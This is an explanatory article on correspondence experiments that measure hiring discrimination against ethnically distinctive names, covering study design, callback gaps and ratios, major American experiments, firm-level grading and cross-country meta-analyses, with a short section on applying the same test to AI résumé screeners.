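# Hiring discrimination against ethnically distinctive names, and what it implies for machine decisions

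## How do researchers test whether a name affects hiring?

In many countries, employers reply less often to a job application when the applicant's name suggests an ethnic minority. Economists and sociologists established this with correspondence experiments, in which they send real employers fictitious written applications, assign the names at random, and count the replies. A distinctive name is one that most readers associate with one ethnic or racial group. A callback is a positive reply, usually an invitation to interview or a request to talk. Correspondence experiments are a type of audit study, a category that also includes tests in which trained people apply in person.

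The method is more than fifty years old and is now very common. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) covers 306 experiments on ethnicity and nine other grounds for discrimination, such as age and disability. The experiments were published between 2005 and 2020 and used more than 900,000 applications in total. Researchers now run the same kind of test on software that reads applications.

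### Why figures on pay and jobs cannot settle it

Black men in the United States earned a little over 20 percent less than white men in the decade or so before 2012, as Neumark reports in *Experimental Research on Labor Market Discrimination* (2018). Discrimination could produce such a difference, but so could differences in schooling, experience or region. The usual way to separate them is a regression:

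Y = β₀ + γR + βX + u

Here Y is a worker's wage, R is 1 for a Black worker and 0 for a white one, X is the set of characteristics the researcher has measured, and u is everything else that affects the wage. The coefficient γ is the part of the racial difference in wages that X does not account for, which may not all be due to discrimination.

The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) explains why γ can overstate or understate discrimination. It includes the effect of any relevant difference that the researcher failed to measure. X may also reflect discrimination. If employers keep Black workers out of well-paid occupations, a regression that controls for occupation hides the effect of that exclusion. In one of the volume's examples, which compares Black and white men 10 to 19 years out of school in 1971, the difference in the logarithm of earnings was 0.452.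 Education, working hours and other measured characteristics accounted for 0.209, which left 0.243 unexplained. Neither part isolates the effect of discrimination, because some of the 0.243 may come from unmeasured differences and some of the 0.209 may come from hours that Black men wanted and could not get.

Asking people about hiring discrimination is not a reliable way to detect it. Employers tend to give interviewers socially acceptable answers, which is why researchers use audits, according to *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017). Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

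Real applicants differ in more than their names, so researchers create fictitious applicants who do not. Researchers cannot assign a race to a person, as the National Research Council points out, but they can vary the race a reader perceives by changing the name on a résumé. If they assign the names at random, the two sets of applications are alike on average in everything else. If callbacks then differ by more than chance would produce, the name caused the difference.

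This method measures discrimination in hiring, but not necessarily in wages. Neumark notes that minority workers may find jobs with employers who do not discriminate. If there are enough of these employers, market wages can be equal even though many other firms turn minority applicants away.

### A correspondence experiment, step by step

Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) describe a large modern example in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*. In 2016 and 2017, they sent 36,880 applications from fictional new graduates to 9,220 American job advertisements.

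The researchers first chose two names for each of six groups. Colin Schneider and Jack Schwartz, for example, were white men, and Darius Jackson and Xavier Washington were Black men. The first names were about equally popular among people born between 1994 and 1996, so that no group's names stood out as rare. The researchers used census data for the surnames. About 96 to 97 percent of people with the chosen white surnames describe themselves as non-Hispanic white, but only 54 to 90 percent of people with the chosen Black surnames, depending on the name, describe themselves as Black.

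What matters in the end is what the employer thinks on reading the name, and for that a survey is the better guide. In one that Braun and colleagues cite, adding a Black surname to a Black first name raised the share of people who took the applicant for Black from 75 to 82.5 percent. Employers who miss the cue treat both groups alike, simply because they have noticed no difference, so a weak name makes discrimination look smaller than it is. Even so, most experimenters skip this check. Quillian and Midtbøen (2020), in *Comparative Perspectives on Racial Discrimination in Hiring*, put the share who test their names beforehand at 17.5 percent. (A name can also suggest social class or immigrant status, which complicates the reading of any result.)

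A computer program chose nearly every element of the résumés separately and at random: one of eight majors, one of twelve state universities, a grade average (which a quarter of the résumés left out), internships, computer skills, and volunteer work. Earlier researchers typically wrote two standard letters and swapped the names between them, so that neither group always had the better letter. Choosing each element separately serves the same purpose and also avoids template bias. If every applicant with a sales internship had attended the same university, researchers couldn't tell whether employers liked the internship or the university.

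The vacancies came from a large online job board and covered six fields, including banking, marketing and customer service. The team left out advertisements that required long experience, a licence or the company's own application form. These choices limit the result to advertised entry-level jobs that a stranger can apply for with a résumé. It does not cover promotions or jobs that people get through acquaintances.

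Each advertisement received four applications over four to seven days, never two on one day and never two from the same university. The spacing was meant to prevent detection, since an employer who suspects a test may discriminate less than usual. Braun and colleagues cannot rule out that some employers noticed, but they expect detection to shrink the measured difference.

Last, the researchers monitored the email and voice accounts they had set up for replies. Researchers also have to define a callback. Lippens and colleagues use a strict definition, which counts only invitations to interview, and a broad one, which counts any positive response, such as a request for more information. Experimenters usually decline invitations at once to waste as little of the employer's time as possible. The employers never consented to take part in the experiment. The ethics boards of two universities ruled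 that it was not research on human subjects, and the team agreed to keep the firms anonymous.

### From actors to letters

The first large hiring test of this kind used actors. In 1966 a British commission on race relations ordered a study of discrimination. W. W. Daniel, who led it, worried that immigrants' own accounts would not convince people who doubted there was a problem, so he sent out matched applicants: first a West Indian or Asian, then a white immigrant from Hungary, then a white Englishman.

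Quillian and Midtbøen count 40 applications to employers, in which 15 white testers and one non-white tester received a positive reply. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, score the same tests differently. They count 27 in which the employer favoured the Englishman over the black or Asian applicant, three with equal treatment, and ten in which neither applicant succeeded. The reviewers evidently disagree about which replies were positive, but both counts show white applicants doing better. The Hungarian was also treated worse than the Englishman, but in 13 of 30 usable tests rather than 27, so foreignness alone does not explain the result. Daniel had deliberately included firms that immigrants had accused of discriminating, so his figures are weak evidence about the average employer. They helped to pass the Race Relations Act of 1968.

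In 1969, Jowell and Prescott-Clarke used letters instead of actors. They answered each white-collar vacancy with two applications, one from a British-born white person and the other from an Asian, West Indian, Australian or Cypriot. In the Asian tests, 26 vacancies produced an invitation for at least one of the pair; 14 employers invited only the British-born applicant and one invited only the Asian. In the Australian tests, 27 vacancies produced an invitation; one employer invited only the British-born applicant and none invited only the Australian. These samples are tiny, but the design has changed little since.

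To test for ethnic discrimination by letter, researchers need names that employers associate with an ethnic group. West Indian names often lacked that association, so later British researchers added a line about schooling in Jamaica to the letters. American researchers had the same difficulty with Black applicants, and written tests became standard in the United States only after Bertrand and Mullainathan used distinctively Black names in an experiment published in 2004.

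Paper applications give researchers more control than in-person tests. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticized in-person tests because nobody can show that two testers behaved identically in an interview, and because testers who expect discrimination may unintentionally act in a way that produces it. Paper applications avoid both problems because the employer responds without meeting a tester.

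A drawback of written tests is that they stop at the callback, and the evidence conflicts on how much discrimination they miss. Quillian and Midtbøen cite an analysis of 12 experiments in eight countries that followed applicants through to job offers. It found about as much discrimination after the callback as before it. Yet Riach and Rich report that in tests the International Labour Office ran in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, the initial stage accounted for nearly 90 percent of the total discrimination, and in Germany for about two thirds. The design may explain part of the difference, because the Labour Office's testers stopped as soon as an employer rejected one applicant in a pair, which left fewer pairs in which later discrimination could appear.

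Heckman and Siegelman raised another objection, which also applies to experiments that use written applications. Suppose two groups are equally productive on average, but one varies more in qualities a résumé does not show. An employer with a high standard may prefer the more variable group, because more of its members will meet that standard. With a different standard or weaker résumés, the preference can reverse. Neumark (2010), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, devised a correction for experiments in which qualifications vary as well as names. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to the few studies with enough information. Just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

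Quillian and Midtbøen answer that an employer who judges a person by how much members of their group vary is still judging by the group, which is discrimination. That seems right, but it leaves a practical problem, because the size of the measured effect would then depend on how strong the researchers happened to make their résumés.

### Callback gap and callback ratio

There are two common ways to express the result. The callback gap is the majority group's callback rate minus the minority group's, in percentage points. The callback ratio is the minority rate divided by the majority rate, so that 1 means equal treatment. With invented figures:

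| Majority rate | Minority rate | Callback gap | Callback ratio | Minority applications needed to match 10 from the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 0.80 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 48% | 2 points | 0.96 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.80 | 12.5 |

The first two rows have the same gap, but to get as many callbacks as a majority applicant, a minority applicant has to send a quarter more applications in the first row and hardly any more in the second. The first and third rows have the same ratio, but minority applicants lose five times as many callbacks per hundred applications in the third. Both measures are valid. The ratio suits comparisons between places or years in which employers reply at very different rates, and the gap shows how many callbacks applicants lose because of their names.

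Some authors, such as Quillian and Midtbøen, divide the white callback rate by the minority rate. Their 1.5 ("50 percent more callbacks" for whites) is equivalent to a callback ratio of 0.67, or a third fewer callbacks for the minority.

Researchers have disagreed about which measure to use. Riach and Rich imagine 100 paired tests for sex discrimination among 25-year-olds: 40 employers invite only the man, 20 only the woman, 20 both and 20 neither. Among 50-year-olds the numbers are 10, 5, 5 and 80. If rejecting both applicants counts as equal treatment, net discrimination is 20 percent for the younger group and 5 percent for the older. If those cases are excluded as uninformative, it is 25 percent for both. The first calculation gives the gap between men's and women's callback rates (60 minus 40, and 15 minus 10), while the ratio of women's callbacks to men's is 0.67 at both ages.

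Chance can also produce a gap in callbacks. With 1,000 applications per group and a true callback rate of 10 percent for everyone, a gap of two points or more in either direction would appear about one time in seven. This is why experimenters send thousands of applications, and why one employer's choice between two applicants proves very little. Riach and Rich mention tests of Austrian accountancy jobs in which employers treated the man and the woman differently in nearly half of cases but favored neither sex overall.

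### Disparate treatment and adverse impact

Correspondence experiments detect what US law calls disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race. If an employer calls back 100 of 1,000 applications with majority names and 80 of 1,000 equivalent applications with minority names, the estimated effect of the name is 2 percentage points (10% − 8%), subject to chance variation.

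Adverse impact, or disparate impact, means that a procedure selects one group at a substantially lower rate, whether or not anyone intended it. Quillian and Midtbøen give the example of hiring through referrals from current employees, which can shut out minorities who have fewer contacts inside the firm. If 60 of 200 majority applicants and 15 of 100 minority applicants have referrals, a firm that interviews only applicants with referrals selects 30% of the majority group and 15% of the minority group, even if it never looks at a name.

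The impact ratio measures this by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, here 15% ÷ 30% = 0.5. By a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny. The callback ratio is calculated in a similar way but compares equivalent applications, while the impact ratio usually compares real applicants, who may differ in many ways. The firm in the example would pass a correspondence experiment in which every applicant had a referral, but its impact ratio would still be 0.5.

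### Putting a machine in the employer's place

Many applications now go first to a screening system, software that scores, ranks or filters applicants before a person decides. Some look for keywords or use statistical models of past decisions. Others use a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, which an employer can instruct to rate a résumé against a job description.

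Researchers test a hiring system by giving it the same application under different names and comparing its decisions. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes this as a correspondence study in which a matching algorithm replaces the employer. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), researchers used 6,007 real entry-level job postings in the United States, created fictitious candidates following an earlier experiment with employers, and had language models evaluate the candidates.

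Software is easier to test than a human recruiter in one respect, because a tester can submit the same résumé twice with only the name changed, which a recruiter would notice. The tester can also repeat the comparison thousands of times without taking up recruiters' time. But software often returns a score rather than a callback, so the tester has to choose a cut-off before computing any gap or ratio. The score is also only part of the decision, since a recruiter may follow or overrule it.

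## What did the largest American experiments find?

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known American experiment, in which applications with white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black names. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes a far larger experiment, in which white names received 9 percent more. The gaps are much closer when measured in percentage points, at 3.2 in the first experiment and 2.1 in the second. The second was also large enough to show that a minority of companies accounted for much of the gap, and to identify some of them.

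### Boston and Chicago, 2001 to 2002

Bertrand and Mullainathan's team answered help-wanted advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs in the Sunday editions of *The Boston Globe* and *The Chicago Tribune*, except those that required applicants to telephone or appear in person. The jobs ranged from cashier to sales manager, and most employers wanted the résumé by fax.

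To choose the names, the two economists searched the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with it. They dropped names that many people did not associate with the expected race, such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black on the birth certificates. The final list had nine first names for each combination of race and sex, including Emily, Anne, Greg and Brad among the white names and Lakisha, Ebony, Jamal and Tyrone among the Black ones.

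The team adapted real résumés job seekers had posted online. They used Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, substituting local schools and employers, so that the fictitious applicants would not resemble real ones too closely. They also sorted the résumés into a higher-quality and a lower-quality pool. Applicants in the higher pool had almost a year more experience on average, had fewer gaps in employment, and were more likely to list honours, volunteer work or computer skills. Education was about the same in both pools.

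The team sent 4,870 résumés in response to 1,323 advertisements. Most advertisements received four résumés, two from each pool, and the team randomly chose one of the two from each pool to carry a Black name.

| Applications | White names called back | Black names called back | Callback gap | Callback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| Boston | 11.63% | 7.76% | 3.9 points | 0.67 |
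| Chicago | 8.06% | 5.40% | 2.7 points | 0.67 |
| Men | 8.87% | 5.83% | 3.0 points | 0.66 |
| Women | 9.89% | 6.63% | 3.3 points | 0.67 |
| Women, sales jobs only | 8.37% | 6.83% | 1.5 points | 0.82 |

An applicant with a white name had to send about ten résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about fifteen. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white name increased callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience did. The ratio was nearly the same in both cities and for both sexes. The gap for women in sales jobs was smaller and could be due to chance.

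Most employers contributed nothing to this result, because 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. Employers treated the two groups equally in another 5 percent of cases, favoured the white applicants in 8.4 percent (111 advertisements) and favoured the Black applicants in 3.5 percent (46 advertisements). The résumés differed in more than the name, so an impartial employer who liked only one of them could have favoured either group by luck. The 111 and 46 are therefore not counts of employers who discriminate against Black and white applicants. But luck cannot easily explain why more than twice as many employers favoured the white applicants.

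Besides the usual limits of a written test, Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names. The names in the experiment accounted for 7.1 percent of Black girls and 3.1 percent of Black boys born in Massachusetts in those years. (The economists also checked whether employers were reacting to the social class a name suggests, and found little sign of it.)

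### Better résumés helped white applicants more

The callback gap between applicants with white names and those with Black names widened from 2.3 percentage points for lower-quality résumés to 4.1 points for higher-quality ones. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names. If employers doubted the skills of Black applicants, a stronger résumé should have narrowed the gap.

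Bertrand and Mullainathan had sorted the résumés by quality using their own judgement, so they repeated the comparison with a statistical method. They used a third of the résumés to estimate which features led to callbacks, then ranked the rest by their predicted chance of a callback. On this measure, the callback rate for Black applicants did rise with a better résumé, from 5.4 to 8.6 percent, but the rate for white applicants rose more, from 7.2 to 13.6 percent.

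This finding is widely cited, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the overall gap. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that if a better résumé added the same number of percentage points for both groups, chance would produce a difference as large as in the first comparison about one time in four, and as large as in the second about one time in ten. Both comparisons point the same way, which is some reason to believe the result. If it is right, Bertrand and Mullainathan point out, training programmes alone will not close the gap, because employers reward Black applicants less for the skills they acquire.

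### From vacancies to companies

Four résumés are too few to show whether a particular employer discriminates. In *Audits as Evidence* (2019), Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters reanalyzed the 1,112 Boston and Chicago openings that had received all four résumés, along with data from two later experiments, to see what they could learn about individual vacancies. They found that discrimination varied greatly from one vacancy to another, but they had too few applications per job to determine exactly what share of jobs involved discrimination. Earlier researchers had also answered whatever advertisements they found, so they rarely had several vacancies from the same company to compare.

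Kline and Walters then worked with Evan Rose to design an experiment that sent repeated job applications to the same companies. They began with the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. They kept the firms that regularly advertised entry-level jobs in many parts of the country and had a hiring website the team could use. This left 108 firms, which together employed about 15 million people.

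The researchers planned to apply for 125 jobs at each firm, each in a different county, so that the results would reflect the company as a whole and not one local manager. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, a day or two apart, with one white and one Black name in every pair, for a total of 1,000 applications per firm. But some vacancies closed early, some websites became harder to use, and the pandemic halted the experiment from March to August 2020. By the end, in 2021, the researchers had sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs, more than twice as many applications as in the experiment by Braun and colleagues.

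The team took its first names from the 2004 list and added ten per group from a database of speeding tickets in North Carolina. They counted a name as distinctive if more than 90 percent of the people with it were of one race. They paired these first names with census surnames to make about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, and sent no firm the same name twice. Software submitted most of the applications and randomly varied the applicants' age, education and work history. When a company required a personality test, the researchers made sure the fictitious applicant passed.

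Kline and colleagues defined a callback broadly, as any attempt by an employer to reach the applicant by voicemail, email or text message within 30 days. Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants. The rate was 25.1 percent for white names and 23.0 percent for Black names, a gap of 2.1 points, or 9 percent of the Black rate. The callback ratio was 0.92. White applicants did better in 12 of the 13 months of the experiment, and the gap was about twelve times its standard error (the typical size of chance error), so luck is not a plausible explanation.

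On average, men and women were equally likely to hear back. But the penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points larger for women than for men, because a female name slightly helped white applicants and slightly hurt Black ones.

### Why 9 percent and not 50?

The smaller percentage gap in the later experiment does not by itself show that discrimination has fallen sharply, because it comes mostly from a higher Black contact rate. A gap of 3.2 points, as in Boston and Chicago, would have been 14 percent of the Black contact rate in the later experiment, compared with 50 percent in those cities. The HBCU Career Center, a careers website, nonetheless describes the newer results as a decrease in disparity from twenty years ago.

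Kline and colleagues compare their result with two other recent American experiments, by Nunley and others (2015) and Agan and Starr (2018). The gaps in all three are similar in percentage points but vary widely as percentages.

| Experiment | Black callback rate | Callback gap | Gap as a share of the Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 6.5% | 3.2 points | 50% |
| Agan and Starr | about 10% | 2.4 points | 23% |
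| Nunley and others | about 15% | 2.6 points | 17% |
| Kline and colleagues | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 9% |

This explains the percentage, but not why the gap in points wasn't much larger than in 2004. If employers turned away a fixed share of the Black applicants they would otherwise have called, the gap in points should grow with the contact rate, and at a rate of 23 percent it should have been several times larger. Within the later experiment, firms that contacted more applicants did have larger gaps in points (a correlation of 0.40). They showed no clear tendency towards smaller percentage gaps, although that estimate is imprecise. So the high contact rate is probably not the full explanation.

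The two experiments may have tested different kinds of employers. Kline and colleagues sampled only giant companies, and they cite a Canadian experiment in which larger employers discriminated less. Bertrand and Mullainathan, however, found no relation between employer size and the callback gap. The jobs, the cities and the way of applying also changed between the two experiments. For these reasons, we cannot determine by comparing them how much discrimination declined between 2002 and 2021, if it declined at all.

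### Separating real differences from luck

The average gap of 2.1 points could mean that every company discriminates a little or that a few discriminate a lot. The measured gaps at individual firms don't show which is true, because they are partly due to chance. Even with hundreds of applications, the standard error for a single firm was often around two points, so a company that treated everyone alike could easily show a gap of that size in either direction. The 108 measured gaps would therefore vary even if all the firms behaved identically.

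Kline and colleagues therefore subtracted the spread that luck would produce:

variance of true gaps ≈ variance of measured gaps − average squared standard error

In an invented example, if the measured gaps had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and each had a standard error of 1.5 points, the variance of the true gaps would be 2.5² − 1.5² = 6.25 − 2.25 = 4, so their standard deviation would be 2 points. In the real data, the standard deviation of the true gaps was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap.

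The researchers checked whether the differences between companies were real by comparing different waves of applications. Luck in one wave is unrelated to luck in the next, so a firm whose gap is above average in both probably discriminates more. This comparison gave a standard deviation of 1.7 points in firms' gaps, and comparing the same firm's jobs in different states gave 1.8. The differences were real, and they persisted over time and across the country.

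Next the team estimated the whole distribution of true gaps, by working backwards from the measured gaps and their standard errors. Most firms turned out to have small gaps, while a few had gaps of more than 5 points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the fifth that discriminated least for under 5 percent. (A lost contact is one that a Black applicant would have received at the rate for white names. There were about 20 of them per 1,000 Black applications.)

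This calculation assumes that no company favours Black names. Some firms' measured gaps did favour Black names, but no more than chance would produce. By contrast, some companies clearly favoured men and others women, and these preferences roughly cancelled out in the average. Industry accounted for about half of the differences between firms in their racial gaps, while the software behind the hiring website accounted for little.

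### Estimating the gap at one company

The firms with the largest measured gaps are usually firms that do discriminate and for which luck also exaggerated the result. Taking those gaps at face value would make the firms look worse than they are. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which means moving each estimate towards the average, and moving it further when it is less precise. In its simplest form:

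adjusted gap = w × measured gap + (1 − w) × average gap

w = variance of true gaps ÷ (variance of true gaps + squared standard error)

One clothing retailer in the experiment had a measured gap of 7.3 points with a standard error of 2.5. Using the standard deviation of 1.9 points, w is 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 6.25), or 0.37, and the adjusted gap is about 4.0 points. Kline and colleagues prefer a version that allows for a few companies with extreme gaps and therefore shrinks large estimates less, giving 4.5 points for this retailer. The worst firm in the experiment, which was in the car trade, had a measured gap of 9.5 points with a standard error of 2.0, and its adjusted gap is still more than 8 points.

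The researchers tested whether such estimates predict a company's later behavior by comparing those from the first three waves with those from the last two. After correction for noise, the correlation was 0.7, so a company's past treatment of Black names was a good guide to its later treatment of them.

### Limiting false accusations

A best estimate of a firm's gap does not establish that the firm discriminates at all, which is what matters in law. Kline and colleagues therefore calculated a p-value for each company, the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the company treated both groups alike. For 31 firms it was below 0.05, the usual threshold. But among 108 firms tested, about five would fall below that threshold by chance even if none discriminated, so accusing all 31 would probably have meant accusing a few innocent companies.

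The team decided that, on average, no more than 5 percent of the firms they identified as discriminating should be falsely accused. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate.

The first is to estimate how many firms could be free of discrimination. The p-values of firms that don't discriminate are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of firms that do cluster near 0. Large p-values therefore come mostly from firms that don't discriminate. Nineteen companies had a p-value above 0.55. Since that range should contain 45 percent of the nondiscriminating firms, there are about 19 ÷ 0.45 = 42 of them, or 39 percent of the total. This is an upper estimate, because some discriminating firms will also have large p-values by chance.

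The second step is to choose a threshold strict enough to exclude nearly all of those 42 firms. At a threshold of 0.0257, about 1.1 non-discriminating firms (42 × 0.0257) would be expected to fall below it by chance. The experiment found 23 firms below the threshold, so the expected share of them wrongly identified as discriminating is 1.1 ÷ 23, or just under 5 percent.

So about 22 of these 23 companies should actually be discriminating. The 23 together accounted for nearly 40 percent of the lost contacts. Three alternative calculations identified 20, 21 and 35 firms, so the result does not depend much on the exact method. It depends more on the assumption that no company favours Black names, because the main method identifies only eight firms if the test allows for discrimination in both directions.

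A company could also have a large average gap because a few of its local managers discriminate heavily. The researchers could not measure directly how many jobs were affected, but they could calculate a minimum from the average gap and the variation between jobs:

share of jobs that discriminate ≥ average² ÷ (average² + standard deviation²)

In the experiment as a whole, the average gap was 2.0 points and the standard deviation across jobs was 7.3 points, so employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7 percent of jobs. At the 23 firms, the minimum was 20 percent. For a company with 125 jobs in the experiment, that means at least 25 jobs, each in a different county, which is hard to blame on a few managers. The true shares may be much higher.

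### Grades for named companies

Kline and colleagues kept the companies anonymous in 2022, but Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) named 97 of them and graded each in *A Discrimination Report Card*. They left out 11 firms that had contacted too few applicants or advertised too few jobs for a reliable result. They also switched to a proportional measure, so that a firm would not look worse just because it contacted more people. At the typical firm, white names had an advantage of about 10 percent.

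The obvious way to present the results would be a list from best to worst, but neighbours on such a list would often be in the wrong order. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in a draft of *A Discrimination Report Card*, explain how they avoided this. They treated each comparison between two firms as a bet. Ranking the pair correctly earns λ points, ranking it wrongly costs 1 point, and calling it a tie earns nothing. If π is the probability that the first firm discriminates more, ranking it as the worse of the two is worthwhile when

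λπ − (1 − π) > 0, or π > 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

Setting λ at 0.25 makes a mistake count four times as much as a correct ranking, which puts the threshold at 80 percent. A computer program searches for the set of grades that does best over all pairs at once. Firms receive the same grade when the evidence is too weak to rank them.

They first tried the method on the 76 first names in the experiment, using only how often employers contacted applicants with each name. It divided the names into two groups, and 20 of the 23 names in the group with lower contact rates were distinctively Black. The method had no information about race, so this is good evidence that it can find a real division in noisy data.

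In the 2023 draft, the method sorted the companies into three grades. The average advantage for white names was 24 percent at the two firms with the worst grade and 3 percent at firms with the best. The researchers then added information about each firm's industry, which let them distinguish four grades. Five firms now received the worst grade, with an average advantage of 22 percent, and eleven received the best. The researchers expected this version to rank about 5 percent of all pairs of firms in the wrong order.

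The version with industry information is more accurate on average, but it makes a company's grade depend partly on how its competitors behaved. A fair employer in a bad industry may therefore receive a worse grade than its own record justifies.

The worst-graded companies were AutoNation, a car retailer, and Genuine Parts Company, which sells car parts, according to ZME Science. WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs* lists Kroger, Mondelez, FedEx, Ryder, Sysco and McLane among the firms with little racial bias. Kline told reporters that such firms show "it's possible to do better". The grades are based on applications sent between 2019 and 2021, so they do not reflect any later changes in hiring.

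## How large is the penalty in other countries, for other groups and over time?

Bertrand and Mullainathan measured a callback ratio of 0.67 in Boston and Chicago, and Kline and colleagues measured 0.92 at large American companies two decades later. Most other experiments are far smaller, and nearly all took place in a single country. Researchers compare countries, groups and decades by combining the results of many experiments statistically, in a meta-analysis. For non-white applicants in Western countries, the average ratios are mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 and show no general improvement over time.

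### Combining many small experiments

A simple average of callback ratios would let a test with 200 applications count as much as one with 80,000. Researchers instead take the logarithm of each ratio, so that half as many callbacks and twice as many are equally far from equal treatment. They then give each experiment a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (σ² + τ²)

σ² = 1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n

Here a is the number of callbacks from m minority applications, and b is the number from n majority applications. σ² measures how much the result of that experiment could vary by chance. τ² measures how much the true ratio varies between experiments because the employers, jobs and applicants differ.

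Suppose researchers send 1,000 applications per group in one experiment and get 75 minority and 100 majority callbacks, a ratio of 0.75. In another, they send 100 per group and get 5 and 10, a ratio of 0.50. The σ² values are 0.021 and 0.28. With τ² at 0.04, the weights are 16.3 and 3.1, and the pooled ratio is 0.70. The larger experiment counts about five times as much as the smaller one, compared with 13 times without τ².

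The value of 0.04 is realistic. *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* (Quillian, Heath and colleagues, 2019) estimated about that much variation among 97 experiments, even after allowing for the country and the minority group. With that much variation, the true ratio in an experiment is commonly a fifth higher or lower than the average.

Publication bias could also exaggerate the average gap, if researchers tend not to publish experiments that find no discrimination. Small experiments are the most vulnerable, because luck affects them more and their null results attract little interest. Researchers therefore usually check whether small experiments report larger gaps than big ones. Quillian, Heath and their co-authors found signs of publication bias in some countries, but correcting for it barely changed their results. They had also emailed nearly 200 addresses to ask for unpublished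 work.

### The American average

*Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) covers all 28 available American experiments with Black or Latino applicants, a total of 55,842 applications for 26,326 jobs. In the 24 experiments conducted since 1989, white applicants received 36 percent more callbacks than Black applicants and 24 percent more than Latino applicants, giving callback ratios of 0.74 and 0.81.

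*Do black lives matter to employers?* describes a later experiment in Boston and Philadelphia that used fictitious applicants with backgrounds in policing, firefighting or code enforcement. Before the killing of George Floyd in 2020, employers responded to 24.5 percent of the white applicants and 17.9 percent of the Black ones. That ratio, 0.73, is very close to the average for Black applicants.

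### France and Sweden have the largest penalties

The 97 experiments in the 2019 analysis used about 200,000 applications in nine countries. The second column of the table below compares each country's callback ratio with the American one, after adjusting for minority group, type of job, applicants' education and way of applying. A figure of 0.70 means the ratio is 30 percent lower than in the United States. The other columns give the unadjusted result for a group that researchers have tested often in that country.

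| Country | Adjusted ratio (US = 1) | Group | Experiments | Callback ratio for that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.70 | Middle Eastern or North African | 16 | 0.56 |
| Sweden | 0.77 | Middle Eastern or North African | 7 | 0.61 |
| Canada | 0.90 | Black | 4 | 0.61 |
| Great Britain | 0.90 | Asian | 10 | 0.63 |
| Belgium | 0.96 | Middle Eastern or North African | 3 | 0.67 |
| Netherlands | 0.97 | Middle Eastern or North African | 8 | 0.74 |
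| Norway | 1.00 | Asian | 4 | 0.74 |
| United States | 1.00 | Black | 26 | 0.74 |
| Germany | 1.09 | Middle Eastern or North African | 5 | 0.81 |

Only France differs from the United States by clearly more than chance would produce. The evidence that Sweden differs is weaker, and the other countries are too close together to rank. Britain's position is especially uncertain because only three of its ten experiments date from 1989 or later, and those three put it near France and Sweden.

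The ranking also assumes that the differences between minority groups are about the same in every country. The researchers needed this assumption because the German experiments tested only Turkish applicants, the Norwegian ones only Pakistani applicants and the Swedish ones only Middle Eastern applicants. Their statistical checks favoured this simpler model, but nobody can test the assumption for groups that a country's researchers never studied.

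Running the same experiment in several countries at once prevents differences in method from being mistaken for differences between countries. Di Stasio and colleagues did this in Germany, Norway, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to study discrimination against Muslims, and Lippens and colleagues count the results in each country separately. However, the applications still don't mean the same thing everywhere, because employers in different countries expect different documents and are familiar with different minorities.

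The ranking does not fit several common explanations of discrimination. Sweden had few colonies outside Europe, yet its penalty is among the largest. Neither local unemployment nor the local share of immigrants predicted the size of the penalty. Being foreign is not the main reason for it, since white immigrants faced a much smaller penalty than non-white applicants, and whether the fictitious applicant was born abroad made no clear difference.

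Quillian and colleagues suggest that hiring procedures may matter more. German applicants usually send school grades and apprenticeship reports with their first application, so employers have less to guess. Discrimination by German landlords is not unusually low, so a general lack of prejudice probably does not explain the low figure in hiring. In the United States, large employers must report the ethnic composition of their workforce, while France largely avoids collecting such data. These explanations are plausible, but nine countries that differ in so many ways are too few to test them.

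White applicants' advantage, measured as their callback rate divided by that of minority applicants, was about 16 percent smaller in experiments with college-educated applicants than in those with applicants who had finished high school or less. Longer résumés might again explain the difference.

### Which groups face the largest penalty?

For worldwide comparisons between groups, the broadest source is the review by Lippens and colleagues, in which 143 of the 306 experiments concern race or national origin. Their 2021 working paper gives these averages:

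| Applicants' origin | Callback ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All ethnic minorities | 0.66 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Arab, Maghrebi or Middle Eastern | 0.54 | 0.48–0.60 |
| East or South-East Asian | 0.57 | 0.42–0.76 |
| Black | 0.64 | 0.57–0.72 |
| South Asian | 0.70 | 0.64–0.77 |
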